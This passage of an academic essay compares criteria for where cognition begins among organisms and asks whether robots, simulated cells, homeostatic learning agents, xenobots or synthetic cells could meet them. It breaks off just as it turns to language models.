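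People also disagree about what has to be continuous. Danièle Moyal-Sharrock objected that Hutto and Myin break the continuity between humans and other animals by saying that content appears only with language. Myin and Jasper van den Herik replied that a gradual process can produce a new kind of ability. This seems right, since water cools gradually and then freezes. Cognition could therefore have a gradual history and still be limited to living things, or to only some of them.

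### Lines at the edge of life

Some theorists put the lower limit of cognition just above autopoiesis, or self-production. *The embodied transcendental* describes Paul Bourgine and John Stewart's mathematical model of a tiny bubble. One chemical, A, passes through the bubble's membrane, and pairs of A molecules combine to form B. The membrane's components gradually decay and leave holes. When a molecule of B touches the edge of a hole, it becomes a new membrane component and helps close the hole. The bubble lasts as long as the holes don't become too large or too numerous.

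The bubble makes its own parts and its own boundary, so it is autopoietic. But Bourgine and Stewart call a system cognitive only if its sensory inputs trigger actions that help keep it viable, and the bubble doesn't need to sense anything. Bourgine (2010) concludes that neither autopoiesis nor cognition requires the other.

Bitbol and Luisi (2004), in *Autopoiesis with or without cognition*, compare a microbe with a vesicle, a simple bubble that takes up a chemical and uses it to reproduce itself. The microbe exchanges many substances with its surroundings through its metabolism, and can adapt when those surroundings change. They regard this exchange and adaptation as the lowest level of cognition and as a requirement for life. By this standard, the vesicle is not alive, even though it produces itself.

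Damiano and Luisi, in *Towards an autopoietic redefinition of life*, build this idea into their definition of life, as a process of "cognitive coupling with the environment". Here "cognitive" distinguishes organisms from chemical systems that merely produce themselves, but it applies to plants as much as to animals.

### Control

Bechtel and Bich also think that all organisms are cognitive, but they hold that only what results from an organism's control mechanisms can count as cognitive. Production mechanisms do things such as building proteins or turning a flagellum, and control mechanisms adjust that work to the circumstances. In *E. coli*, the flagellum is a production mechanism, while the receptors and the signalling proteins that affect its motor are a control mechanism.

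For Bechtel and Bich, a control mechanism makes a decision by measuring conditions, evaluating the alternatives and selecting one. Their simplest example is an enzyme with two binding sites. When a molecule attaches to one site, the enzyme changes shape, which alters how fast the other site catalyses a reaction. The enzyme's structure determines how it responds, and Bechtel and Bich call this a norm because the organism built the enzyme and depends on what it does.

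This is a very low standard for a decision. In mammals, hormones from the pancreas coordinate the storage and release of sugar, so by this standard the pancreas would constantly be making decisions. Bechtel and Bich might accept this, because they think organisms have many decision-makers and no single one in charge. They also hedge, saying that these activities are cognitive "in a minimal sense" or at least relevant to explaining cognition. The second claim is weaker, because the foundations of cognition need not themselves be cognitive.

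### Sensing and moving

Van Duijn and colleagues want a stricter criterion for cognition, which they illustrate with *E. coli*. The bacterium normally feeds on glucose, but when glucose is scarce and lactose is plentiful, it switches on the genes for digesting lactose. It also swims towards food. Switching sugars changes the cell's metabolism itself, whereas swimming moves the cell to where conditions for its metabolism are better. They hold that cognition begins with activities like swimming, in which an organism coordinates what it senses with how it moves.

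They drew the line at sensorimotor coordination because it can become more complex without turning into something else. A monkey reaching for fruit coordinates sensing and moving, as the bacterium does, but uses a nervous system instead of signalling proteins. Metabolism doesn't develop into reaching in any comparable way.

A bacterium that can't move fails this test, however well it regulates its genes. Plants are hard to classify because they move mostly by growing. A root that curves away from salt changes its position in response to what it senses, but does so by adding new tissue.

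It is also unclear why movement should matter so much. Bechtel and Bich count the sugar switch as control, because a protein blocks the relevant genes until a particular molecule binds to the protein. Keijzer has objected to views like theirs on the grounds that cognition requires a body acting in the world. They reply that an activity is cognitive because the agent selects what to do. Mental arithmetic supports them to some extent, since a person can do it while sitting still. Van Duijn and colleagues could answer that arithmetic developed late and depends on a brain that evolved to control movement.

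### A mind with a life of its own

In *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*, Barandiaran and Moreno accept that an organism which maintains and regulates itself has purposes of its own, but they deny that this makes it cognitive. Failing at a cognitive task doesn't necessarily threaten an organism's survival. In their view, the opposite of cognitive success is something like a coma, "madness" or incoherent behaviour, rather than death. They conclude that a mind must have standards of its own, beyond those of metabolism.

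They look for these standards in the nervous system. As an animal develops, it builds patterns of brain activity and behaviour that depend on one another for stability, and it compensates for whatever disrupts them. A smoking habit may be an example. It tends to sustain itself, and interrupting it triggers behaviour that restores it, even though smoking harms the body.

Moreno and other colleagues argued in 1997 that this sort of independence requires neurons, because nervous systems work fast and are partly insulated from the slower processes of metabolism. A bacterium's swimming, they argued, could equally well be described as a modification of its metabolic pathways. Van Duijn and colleagues reply that *E. coli*'s signalling system depends on metabolism for energy but has a separate organisation. They also ask what function neurons perform that other structures couldn't.

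Adler's finding that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use supports van Duijn and colleagues on this point, because it shows that the cell's steering is partly independent of its metabolism. But that independence also makes it harder to say that the cell prefers what it swims towards. Preferences based on need are easier to attribute to *A. brasilense*, the soil bacterium that ignores foods it can't use, but its steering is much less independent. If preference comes from an organism's vital needs and cognition comes from independence of those needs, *A. brasilense* ranks higher on preference and *E. coli* ranks higher on cognition.

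Bechtel and Bich offer a different counterexample, the daily clock of the cyanobacterium *Synechococcus elongatus*. A protein called KaiC has two sites that gain and lose phosphate in a fixed order:

| Phosphate on KaiC | Time of day |
|---|---|
| Neither site | Early morning |
| First site only | Late afternoon |
| Both sites | Early evening |
| Second site only | Late night |

This cycle affects the activity of more than 170 genes. In constant light, the cells and their descendants kept up a daily rhythm for the full two weeks that the researchers measured it. Bechtel and Bich call the clock an internal model of the time of day, and argue that bacteria can therefore have internal models without neurons.

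The clock shows that a cell can be guided by something other than its present surroundings. It is a weaker reply to the claim that minds need standards of their own, because the clock serves the cell's metabolism and is even corrected by a chemical change that occurs when photosynthesis stops. But Barandiaran and Moreno's argument is also incomplete, because it gives a reason to require independent standards without showing that only neurons could provide them.

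### The same organisms under each criterion

Sims draws the line between cognitive and non-cognitive organisms at allostasis, so a cognitive organism has to prepare for changes before they happen and not just correct deviations. The table applies this criterion to five organisms, along with criteria based on metabolism (Bitbol and Luisi), control (Bechtel and Bich), sensing and moving (van Duijn and colleagues) and a nervous system (Barandiaran and Moreno). Some entries are inferences from what the proposers wrote, because they didn't judge all these cases themselves.

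| Organism | Metabolism | Control | Preparation | Sensing and moving | Nervous system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-motile bacterium | Yes | Yes | Only if it prepares for something, for example by using a daily clock | No | No |
| *E. coli* | Yes | Yes | Yes: warmth makes it prepare for less oxygen | Yes | No |
| Slime mould | Yes | Yes | Probably: it slows down when a dry spell is due, but nobody has shown that this helps | Yes | No |
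| Plant | Yes | Yes | Yes: trees form buds before winter | Unclear: it moves mostly by growing | No |
| Nematode | Yes | Yes | Yes: crowding can make a young worm enter a hardy, non-feeding stage | Yes | It has neurons, but may lack the independent standards |

*E. coli* meets every criterion except the last, but different activities meet different criteria. Bechtel and Bich's criterion counts switching to lactose as cognitive, but van Duijn and colleagues' does not. The same is true of shutting down its genes for using oxygen when it gets warm, which also fits Sims's criterion. Swimming towards sugar meets the first two criteria, but it meets Sims's only if a rise in sugar is a sign of something still to come.

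An organism can therefore meet Sims's criterion without meeting van Duijn and colleagues', or the reverse. A bacterium that has a clock but can't swim could meet only Sims's, while one that swims but never prepares for anything would meet only theirs. Sims's main example, yeast preparing to digest galactose, resembles the sugar switch that van Duijn and colleagues classify as mere metabolism. More experiments on yeast won't resolve this disagreement, because both sides can accept the same facts.

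### Starting from evolution instead of a definition

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims compare such disputes with the many-headed hydra, because each answer produces new questions and further criteria. They include Sims's own criterion among these answers. They propose asking instead how far back in the tree of life researchers can find processes that work like those studied in traditional cognitive science, or that share a history with them. Researchers would assume neither that all organisms have cognition nor that only animals with neurons do, and would revise their working definitions as results came in.

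One of their examples is habituation, a simple form of learning in which an organism gradually stops responding to a repeated stimulus. Slime moulds habituate even in experiments that rule out sensory fatigue as the explanation. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims ask how much more closely this would have to resemble habituation in rodents before cognitive scientists took an interest.

This is a good challenge, but it relies on a definition of habituation that psychologists developed by studying animals. The question about the tree of life also starts from traditional cognitive science, which brings back some of the human-centredness that Lyon wanted to avoid. Like Lyon's toolkit, the evolutionary approach replaces one large definition with several smaller ones, and this is its main advantage.

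Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims also warn against inferring shared ancestry from similar behaviour. If all organisms inherited the same cognitive toolkit, the last common ancestor of all life must have had it. But the leaves of ferns and flowering plants may have evolved separately from those of clubmosses, yet botanists call them all leaves. Bacterial memory could likewise be real memory even if ours evolved separately. Separate origins would, however, remove one reason to expect every organism to have memory.

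Bacteria in a biofilm, a dense colony attached to a surface, signal to one another using potassium ion channels. Neurons use potassium channels too, and in both cases the signals contribute to a kind of memory. Even with this shared mechanism, researchers would have to explain why the two kinds of memory work so differently.

Evolution also removes abilities, so a simple living species can be a poor guide to its ancestors. Choanoflagellates, the closest single-celled relatives of animals, lack some of the genes that animal cells use to stick together. Their ancestors probably had these genes and lost them, because *Capsaspora*, a more distant single-celled relative of animals, has them. A microbe that can't learn might similarly have had ancestors that could.

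### Measuring search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin propose to measure how much better an organism does than chance. They describe a problem by its possible states, the moves between them, the limits on those moves, how good each state is for the organism, and how far ahead the organism can look. They then compare the average cost of reaching a goal by random moves, τ_blind, with the organism's average cost, τ_agent. Search efficiency is

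K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent).

A K of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each additional unit means it is ten times more efficient.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical signal. It takes about 100 seconds to travel 100 micrometres. They estimate that random crawling would take between 15,000 and 20,000 seconds, which gives a K of about 2.2 to 2.3. Another standard formula for the random walk gives a K of about 1.9 to 2.

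The second example is a flatworm, *Dugesia japonica*. Barium chloride destroys its head, but many worms regrow one that tolerates the chemical. By day 37 the new head is complete, and about 2,700 genes have changed their activity. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm needed to find the right combination of just ten of these genes:

1. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700.
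2. The worm has about 100,000 stem cells. If each tried one new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds.
3. The worm took 37 days, or about 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds.
4. K is therefore log₁₀(6 × 10²⁷ / 3.2 × 10⁶), or about 21.

They call this a conservative estimate, but it depends heavily on the figure of ten genes. If the worm needed the right combination of only three, there would be about 3.3 × 10⁹ possibilities. The same cells could try them all in about 3.5 × 10⁹ seconds, and K would be about 3. This one change reduces the worm's advantage over chance by a factor of about 10¹⁸. The calculation also assumes that a blind search has to try every combination, although several might work.

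Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as the random search used for comparison. They reasonably see it as a virtue that researchers have to state their assumptions. K could be very useful for comparing normal and mutant amoebae on the same task, because the random search would be the same for both. Comparing an amoeba's K of 2 with a flatworm's 21 is much less informative.

Beating a random search doesn't show that something is cognitive. A pebble dropped into a pond reaches the bottom far sooner than it would by moving at random. Chis-Ciure and Levin can exclude the pebble because their description of a problem includes the system's own goals or conditions for survival, and a pebble has none. But this exclusion depends on the argument that self-maintenance creates intrinsic norms, not on K, which measures only how efficiently a system reaches its goals.

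They agree that K isn't the same as cognition in Adams's demanding sense, but they suggest that the best place to look for the mark of the cognitive is in this kind of efficiency. They ask what they have measured if it isn't cognition. One answer is efficiency itself, which cognition often improves but reflexes and good body design can improve too.

### Can a universal property explain anything?

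A defender of universal cognition can point out that all organisms metabolise, yet biologists don't find the word "metabolic" empty. It applies to some of what happens to a rabbit, such as digesting grass, but not to everything, such as falling off a ledge. Metabolism also varies between organisms. A carrot makes sugar using sunlight, whereas a rabbit has to eat. Biologists explain this difference by comparing two kinds of metabolism, without denying that either organism has one.

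This is a good reply to the claim that a property is useless if every organism has it. The rabbit and the carrot could both be cognitive and still differ in how they sense, remember and choose. Bechtel and Bich even consider it an advantage that every organism has control mechanisms, because researchers can study decision-making in bacteria, which are simple enough for them to identify most of the parts involved.

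But the comparison helps only those who specify which processes are cognitive, as Lyon and Bechtel and Bich do. It doesn't help defenders of the identity thesis, who count the whole process of living as cognitive. The comparison also shows only that universal cognition could be a useful idea. Biochemists have good reason to treat metabolism as one kind of thing because they have found many of the same reactions and energy-carrying molecules throughout life. Memory and decision making still lack this kind of support, and Lyon's comparison with respiration had the same weakness.

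A universal claim is also more informative if a discovery could refute it. Bechtel and Bich argue that every cell needs control mechanisms, because none has the energy or space to make all its possible proteins at once. Some bacteria that live inside insect cells, where conditions are unusually stable, have lost most of their regulatory genes. If researchers found one that had lost all control over its own processes, Bechtel and Bich would have to accept that it was alive but not cognitive. This discovery couldn't refute the identity thesis, since whatever the bacterium did to stay alive would count as cognition.

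## Could a built system meet the criteria?

In 2021 Sims asked whether a machine could also have weak intentionality, and concluded that a simple robot would not. He imagines a robot cell that learns regularities in its surroundings and uses them to act in advance. Its programmers could also make it swim away from water that is too hot or too cold for the parts that move it. If warm water usually came just before scalding water, the robot could learn to leave as soon as the water got warm.

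This looks like preparing for B after detecting A, as Sims's rule requires. His argument that it isn't weakly intentional runs as follows:

1. Weak intentionality answers to norms that are intrinsic to a system and concern the whole of it.
2. Programmers chose the robot's temperature limits, so the limits are not intrinsic to the robot.
3. The limits protect only some of its parts, and the other parts can work without those.
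4. The robot could therefore keep its temperature right while "starving to death", because it never looks for energy.
5. So a safe temperature isn't a goal for the whole robot, however well it learns to anticipate heat.

*E. coli* is different, according to Sims, because damage to any important part spreads. If its flagellar motor breaks, the cell can't reach food, which harms all its other parts. In a footnote, he says he suspects that a robot would need something like metabolism to have norms of this kind, but he leaves the argument for future work.

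### Who set the target?

*E. coli* cells don't set their own limits either; they inherit them from ancestors that natural selection favoured. Sims can't object to targets that come from outside the individual, because his rule allows a yeast cell to inherit the link between low glucose and no glucose.

He could reply that selection keeps a setting because it helped organisms to survive, whereas programmers choose settings for their own purposes. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) gives an example that helps assess this reply. Bourgine and Stewart imagined a robot that moves around a table and must neither stop nor fall off the edge. They counted it as cognitive if it used its sensors to meet these conditions. Froese and Ziemke add a third condition, that the robot must stay on one side of the table. Crossing the middle would then count as a failure, although it makes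 no difference to the robot.

This is a good objection to the rule about sides, but falling off the edge does affect the robot, because the fall could break it. A programmer who wants the robot to last will program it to avoid the edge, and selection would favour the same behaviour in a robot that could reproduce. So what happens to the system when it misses the target seems more important than who set the target. For example, farmers have bred dairy cows for human purposes for thousands of years, but the need for water is still the cow's own, because the cow dies without it.

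### Keeping warm while starving

Animals can also regulate their temperature while they starve. A male emperor penguin incubating an egg goes without food for about four months of the Antarctic winter and stays warm by huddling with other males. Nobody concludes from this that warmth matters only superficially to the penguin. The penguin will get cold when its fat eventually runs out, just as the robot will be unable to swim away from hot water when its battery runs out.

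The starving robot mainly shows that its programmers gave it one target when it needed two. They could add a second target for its battery charge, and they could also make its parts depend on one another much more. Suppose the robot has a battery, a motor and a thermometer, and heat damages only the motor. In one version people charge the battery, and in the other the robot has to swim to a bright place where a solar panel charges it.

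| Part that fails | If people charge the robot | If the robot has to swim to the light |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | The motor and thermometer stop. | The motor and thermometer stop. |
| Thermometer | The motor eventually overheats. | The motor overheats, and then the battery runs down. |
| Motor | Nothing else stops. | The battery runs down, and then the thermometer stops. |

Among three parts, there are six possible dependencies in which one part stops if another fails. The first robot has three of these and the second has all six, so a single change to the design makes every part depend on every other. Organisms often lack this complete interdependence, since people live without an appendix and a tree can survive losing several branches.

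Dependence of this kind is clearly a matter of degree, and Sims has since written about it in that way. In an article on robots, Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, calls a system's tendency to bring about states that let it go on maintaining itself "self-concern". He gives three conditions that he considers necessary for self-concern in organisms, though not sufficient:

- The system controls the flow of energy between itself and its surroundings.
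- The parts of its body that meet the surroundings carry information about both the surroundings and its own state.
- Its parts, from the smallest to the largest, share "a degree of common fate".

The robot that swims to the light could be built to meet all three criteria to some extent. But unlike *E. coli*, it stays intact when it runs out of energy, and it will work again if somebody recharges its battery. Nave found the same difference between a cell and the control centre of an electricity grid. Sims mentions it in 2021 when he says that every part of an organism is a product of its metabolism. His case against the robot is much stronger if it rests on this point instead of on programming, modular parts or starvation.

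A biogenic objection to machine cognition may apply only to machines that don't make and repair themselves. Sims (2022) says that his approach places no biological requirements on artificial intelligence. A machine may need processes that do the same job as those in living things, but not the same processes.

### Two design principles

Froese and Ziemke turned the enactivist account of organisms into two principles for people who build machines:

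- The system must be able to generate its own identity "at some level of description". Roughly, it has to make itself into a distinct individual and keep itself one.
- The system must actively regulate its dealings with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its viability.

The first principle excludes nearly all robots, because a robot is still the same machine when switched off, whereas an organism that permanently stops its activity is no longer an organism. The second principle is Di Paolo's adaptivity in a form that engineers can test. It is easier to satisfy because Froese and Ziemke allow a weaker version, in which a designer or simulated evolution imposes the limit. They consider both principles necessary for things to have meaning from the system's own point of view, but don't claim they are sufficient.

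They also explain why engineers can't solve the problem by adding a module for motivation. One robot they discuss has two inputs meant to represent hunger and thirst. These inputs affect what the robot does, but calling one of them "thirst" doesn't make the robot need water. An engineer could swap the labels without changing anything about the robot.

Froese and Ziemke call the first principle the "hard problem" of enactive AI. They think designers should create conditions in which an agent forms itself, without directly influencing it. In their view, this also rules out evolving an agent in a computer, because an evolutionary program has to start with individuals that someone has already specified.

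### Machines that regulate themselves

In 1948 Ashby built an early regulating machine, the homeostat. It consisted of four connected boxes, each with a magnetic needle that moved in response to electric currents from all four. If a needle swung too far from the centre, a switch in its box kept changing the box's connections among 25 random settings until the needle settled. The four boxes together had 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations of settings. When Ashby reversed one of the connections so that it pushed a needle away from the centre, the switches changed the settings until the machine was stable again.

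The homeostat adapted to faults without any information about what had gone wrong. Froese and Ziemke value Ashby's work as early proof that behaviour can look intelligent without equally intelligent machinery. But a homeostat is in no worse condition with its needles at the edge than in the centre, so it had nothing to gain from settling.

In 2000, Di Paolo described simulated robots based on Ashby's idea, and in 2003 he used them to argue for robotics inspired by organisms. Simulated evolution selected the robots for approaching a series of lights and for keeping the firing of their artificial neurons between an upper and a lower limit. When a neuron's firing crossed either limit, an inherited rule changed the strength of its incoming connections.

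Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, which made them turn away from the lights. This pushed some neurons out of their range, so their connections changed until the neurons were back within it. By then some of the robots were approaching lights again. They also recovered from other disturbances they had never encountered during their evolution.

This is impressive because nobody had selected the robots to cope with swapped sensors. However, Froese and Ziemke point out that the link between stable neurons and finding the light is largely arbitrary. The evolutionary program happened to connect the two, but it could have produced a robot whose neurons settled down while it kept moving away from the light. The link is closer in a bacterium that steers by its metabolism, because leaving the food reduces the energy supply the cell monitors.

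Other simulated robots can learn what a temperature means. Eduardo Izquierdo and Inman Harvey evolved one that had to find "food", which was sometimes in the warmer direction and sometimes in the colder. The robot learned which way to go, improved over successive trials, and changed its behaviour when the researchers reversed the arrangement. The connections between its neurons were fixed, and it apparently used the slowest neuron to keep track of which kind of environment it was in. Machines can therefore learn a correlation, as Sims requires, but the obstacle is that this robot didn't need the "food".

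### Giving a learner needs

Reinforcement learning, a method of training programs by rewarding them, normally leaves the designer to decide what earns a reward. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the agent's internal state instead. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out an influential version in 2014. In the simplest case, with a single internal variable, an agent's drive D is the distance between its present level h and its target h*:

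D = |h* − h|.

The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive afterwards. Suppose the target for energy is 10 and a meal adds 4. An agent at 4 has a drive of 6, and the meal reduces it to 2, so the reward is 4. An agent at 9 has a drive of 1, but the meal takes it to 13 and raises its drive to 3, so the reward is −2. The same meal is therefore good for a hungry agent and bad for one that is nearly full. Keramati and Gutkin showed that an agent that maximises its reward, giving somewhat less weight to later rewards, also keeps its internal variables close to their targets.

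In 2024 Naoto Yoshida and colleagues combined this method with deep learning, which let it handle more complicated simulated bodies and visual input. The trained agents changed their behaviour according to their internal state. The researchers also compared several definitions of reward, and reduction in drive worked best.

What these agents seek changes with their needs, much as it does in *A. brasilense*, so they seem to pass the test that scales and thermostats failed. But the test works only if the needs are real. In a simulation, "energy" is a number that matters only because the programmer has decided that something will happen when it gets too low. Often the agent "dies" and the trial ends. The program then starts another trial with everything the agent has learned intact, and the agent may die thousands of times before it learns to survive. A bacterium can't learn from its own death,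 although a population of bacteria can adapt through the deaths of its members.

Sims includes homeostatic reinforcement learning among the methods that treat maintaining internal balance as central to behaviour, but he thinks current research on artificial intelligence fails to address self-concern directly. His example is a program that recognises threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten.

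Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose giving a machine a body it could lose. They ask whose goals an intelligent machine achieves, and answer that it should have self-preservation as a goal of its own. Their robots would be made of soft materials with sensors throughout, so they could detect damage and regulate their own condition. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio expect such a robot to develop an "artificial equivalent of feeling" to guide it towards survival.

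This was a proposal, and there was no robot to test it on. A soft body would give a robot more to monitor than a hard one, which tends to work normally until something breaks. But being easy to damage is different from being precarious. A soap bubble is easy to damage but does nothing to preserve itself, and a soft robot could sit inactive for as long as its rubber lasted. The prediction about feelings needs even more support, because a bacterium also avoids danger and may feel nothing.

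In 2022 Man and Damasio, with Hartmut Neven, tried a related idea in software. They trained artificial neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, and made each network's classifications raise or lower its own learning rate. A network that made mistakes could therefore damage its ability to learn. These networks adapted better than ordinary ones when the researchers kept changing which label went with which picture, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

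This vulnerability affects the learner itself, so it is less superficial than a number labelled "energy". The work also shows that needs can make a learner more flexible, which is a practical reason to build them in. But a network with a ruined learning rate still exists in full, and anyone with a saved copy can restore it.

### Could a habit be enough?

Some enactivists look for self-maintenance in a robot's behaviour rather than its material. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits are a higher form of autonomous identity, beyond the organism, and what this would mean for robots. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, argue that behaviour is in error when an agent's goals and its patterns of sensing and moving no longer fit together.

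Their main example is a mistake babies make. A baby who has found a toy several times in one place may keep reaching there after watching someone hide it in another. Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a breakdown of coordination among the baby's goals and patterns of behaviour, without mentioning natural selection or any danger to the baby's life.

Basing a robot's preferences on its habits resembles Barandiaran and Moreno's view that a mind has standards of its own, and it is more promising than trying to make robots hungry. If a robot's patterns of behaviour really depended on one another and it worked to restore them, a disruption could count as a failure for that organisation even if the robot's body was undamaged. Di Paolo's robots have a little of this mutual dependence, since neural stability and approaching lights came to support each other. But the result would be a different kind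 of preference from the one biogenic theorists find in bacteria. The robot would seek conditions that preserved its habits, and those conditions might not help to maintain the robot itself.

### Real and simulated metabolism

EcoBot-II, a robot that Chris Melhuish and colleagues developed in Bristol, gets closer to having a metabolism. Microbes in its fuel cells produce electricity by digesting unrefined food such as dead flies. The team called this a symbiosis between robot and microbes. Froese and Ziemke agree, and don't consider the robot itself metabolic, because it uses the energy to run rather than to make itself.

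Froese and Ziemke suggest that a later version of the robot might collect all its own food. Its foraging would keep the microbes alive, and the microbes would power the foraging. This cycle would be precarious even though the robot's body wasn't, so the cycle might have an identity of its own. Froese and Ziemke admit that nobody has the tools to identify such an individual in practice. The idea could also count too many things as individuals, since a farmer and a tractor depend on each other in a similar way.

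A simulated metabolism is easier to build. Egbert and colleagues, for example, modelled cells that steer by the state of their own chemistry. If one of these cells runs out of food, its catalyst disappears. This counts as failing by the cell's own standard if the simulated reactions sustain something, but not if they only describe something that would.

Searle argued in 1980 that a computer simulation of a storm does not make anyone wet. Some simulations do reproduce what they simulate, since a computer that simulates adding two numbers does add them, but metabolism seems more like the storm. A cell's reactions maintain its enzymes and membrane. In a simulation, a catalyst is a number in the computer's memory. If that number falls to zero, the memory is undamaged, and if someone unplugs the computer, a well-fed simulated cell disappears as quickly as a starving one. The hardware and electricity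 supply maintain the number, and the simulated reactions only change its value.

A programmer could make the stakes more real by having the computer delete the whole program when the catalyst runs out. Tom Ray's Tierra, from around 1990, did something similar. Short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and another program erased some of them when the memory filled up. But unlike a cell, a program in Tierra doesn't have to do anything to stay intact between being copied and being erased.

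Enactivists disagree about whether a computer model of a self-producing system could be self-producing itself. Froese and Ziemke avoid the question by using models as complicated thought experiments, which show what follows from a theory's assumptions. This seems the right way to use Egbert's model cells, which don't themselves prefer food.

### Xenobots and synthetic cells

Most of the machines above are both built and nonliving, so it is hard to tell which property counts against them. Biologists have now built living things.

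In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Levin and Josh Bongard reported the first xenobots, named after the frog *Xenopus laevis*. An evolutionary program tested thousands of simulated bodies made from two kinds of block, one passive and one that contracted. The team then built some of the best designs by hand from the skin and heart muscle cells of frog embryos. The xenobots were less than a millimetre wide, moved across a dish, closed up again when cut, and lived for about a week on the yolk stored in their cells. In 2021 the same four researchers reported that xenobots in a dish of loose frog cells pushed some of the cells into piles, which developed into new xenobots.

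Each cell in a xenobot maintains itself and has needs, as it would in a frog, but it is less clear whether the whole xenobot does. Its designers wanted it to walk, so it fails by their standard if it goes round in circles. But when it closes a wound, it seems to be restoring its own organisation, which nobody designed it to do. However, xenobots don't eat, and the first ones moved because heart cells contract by themselves. To show that a xenobot prefers one place to another, researchers would have to find that it steers according to what it needs.

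*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) mentions a similar case, the Anthrobots, which form from adult human cells with a normal genome. Neither frogs nor humans have ancestors that lived as tiny swimming clumps. If evolutionary history were the only source of standards, the cells would have them but the clump would not. A researcher who thinks a wound is bad for the clump must therefore appeal to its present organisation.

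Synthetic cells separate design from organisation even more clearly. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with only 473 genes. They had chosen the genes, made the genome chemically and used it to replace the genome of a cell from a related species. As the cell grew and divided, its descendants replaced the original parts with ones made according to the new genome.

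This bacterium makes and maintains itself, so it satisfies Froese and Ziemke's first principle. Yet people influenced it heavily and directly, which Froese and Ziemke say a designer must not do. They seem to have confused how a system starts with how it keeps going. They could fairly answer that the team cut down a natural genome rather than inventing one, and didn't know what 149 of the genes did. But that answer concerns how much people understood, not whether the cell sustains itself.

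The minimal cell meets the second principle less well. It can't swim, it has lost many of the genes that regulate other genes, and it depends on researchers for a rich and stable supply of nutrients. Di Paolo's robots, by contrast, regulate their behaviour flexibly but do nothing to maintain themselves. A system can therefore have much self-maintenance with little flexible regulation, or the reverse.

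In 2023 another team reported that a version of the minimal cell, after evolving in the laboratory for 2,000 generations, had regained the fitness it lost when its designers removed genes. The cell needed nutrients just as much at the start as at the end. Yet if only selection could make a cell's standards its own, this cell's standards would have become its own at some point during those generations. This is further evidence against the view that the source of a cell's standards decides whether they are its own.

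Other researchers are trying to build cells from the bottom up by putting molecules such as enzymes into artificial membranes. So far they have mostly reproduced a cell's functions one or a few at a time. A cell built this way that fed, repaired and regulated itself would have no living parent. Sims's argument wouldn't count against it, though, because he objects to machines for lacking a certain organisation, which this cell would have.

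### Levin: scale instead of material

Levin goes much further. In his view, goals don't require metabolism, and what matters about them is their size. He defines a system's "cognitive light cone" by the largest goal it can pursue. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains the events that can affect it or be affected by it.

A goal here is a state the system works to reach or restore, whether or not it knows it has one. Pezzulo and Levin say that at the lowest level a light cone shows the size of the setpoints a homeostatic system pursues. A bacterium deals with the nearby sugar concentration over a short time. A person can buy sugar for a cake, or try to stabilise world food prices for the next century. Groups of cells fall in between. An axolotl's cells, for example, can together rebuild a lost leg, although no single cell has that goal.

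Pezzulo and Levin judge whether a system pursues a goal intelligently by a definition attributed to William James, which describes intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means. Their examples include the kidney tubules of newts. Normally, eight to ten cells form a ring around each tubule. Researchers produced newts with extra copies of the genome in their cells, which made the cells larger. These newts formed the same tubules from fewer cells, and when the cells were enormous, a single cell bent round on itself to form a tubule.

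This definition doesn't mention life, and Pezzulo and Levin say it doesn't exclude machines in advance. They suggest that even a sorting algorithm could show some flexibility if it worked around defects. They doubt that a simple loop through a list of numbers would qualify, but they want researchers to test this by experiment.

The 2026 version also gives the light cone many dimensions, including reach in space and time, the complexity of a system's goals, the range of means available to it, and how much beyond itself it cares for. These needn't increase together. A honey bee, for example, can navigate over a large area but doesn't look very far ahead. This improves on measuring complexity by future-orientedness alone.

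But a light cone doesn't show whose goals it contains. The light cone of Britain's grid control centre covers more space than a bee's, but the goal belongs to the people who use the electricity. Measuring the goal more precisely won't help decide whether the system would be worse off for missing it, which is what Sims asked about his robot.

Levin might reject the question. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, he argues that calling a system a "machine" or "intelligent" is a proposal for how to interact with it, not a statement of what it really is. Treating a body as a machine works well for a surgeon but not for a psychotherapist. He asks why only evolution should be able to make minds when engineers can use trial and error too. He also asks what people who divide living things from machines would say about a being that was half human cells and half circuits.

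These questions challenge anyone who bases the division on origin or material. They don't undermine Sims's argument if it rests on self-maintenance, because hybrid beings can maintain themselves to different degrees. Levin's pragmatism also leaves out a difference between a thermostat and a bacterium. It may be useful to treat both as having goals, but only the bacterium dies if it fails to meet them, regardless of which method an engineer finds useful.

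Levin's other statements bring him closer to Sims than this suggests. Pezzulo and Levin say that organisms are autopoietic and generate their own goals, whereas people supply artificial systems with goals and data. They recommend that engineers start with a minimal, persisting self when building a machine, instead of adding autonomy later. Levin largely agrees that the machines made so far are nothing like life, although he doesn't expect this to remain true for long.

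Levin also has a lot in common with Lyon. Both start with cells instead of people, expect complex abilities to grow out of simpler ones, and want experiments to determine what a system can do. Levin places himself in the same tradition as Maturana and Varela, whose theory was one of Lyon's two sources. But Lyon ties cognition to an organism's needs, whereas Levin requires goals but not needs. Lyon's definition excludes thermostats, while Levin thinks a heating engineer should regard them as having "nano-goals".

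## Language models and AI agents under the same criteria

Di Paolo's robots and Egbert's model cells regulate something but have no concepts. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can discuss galactose, black widow spiders and next year's harvest, but it is hard to say what they need for themselves.

### Weights, conversations and agents

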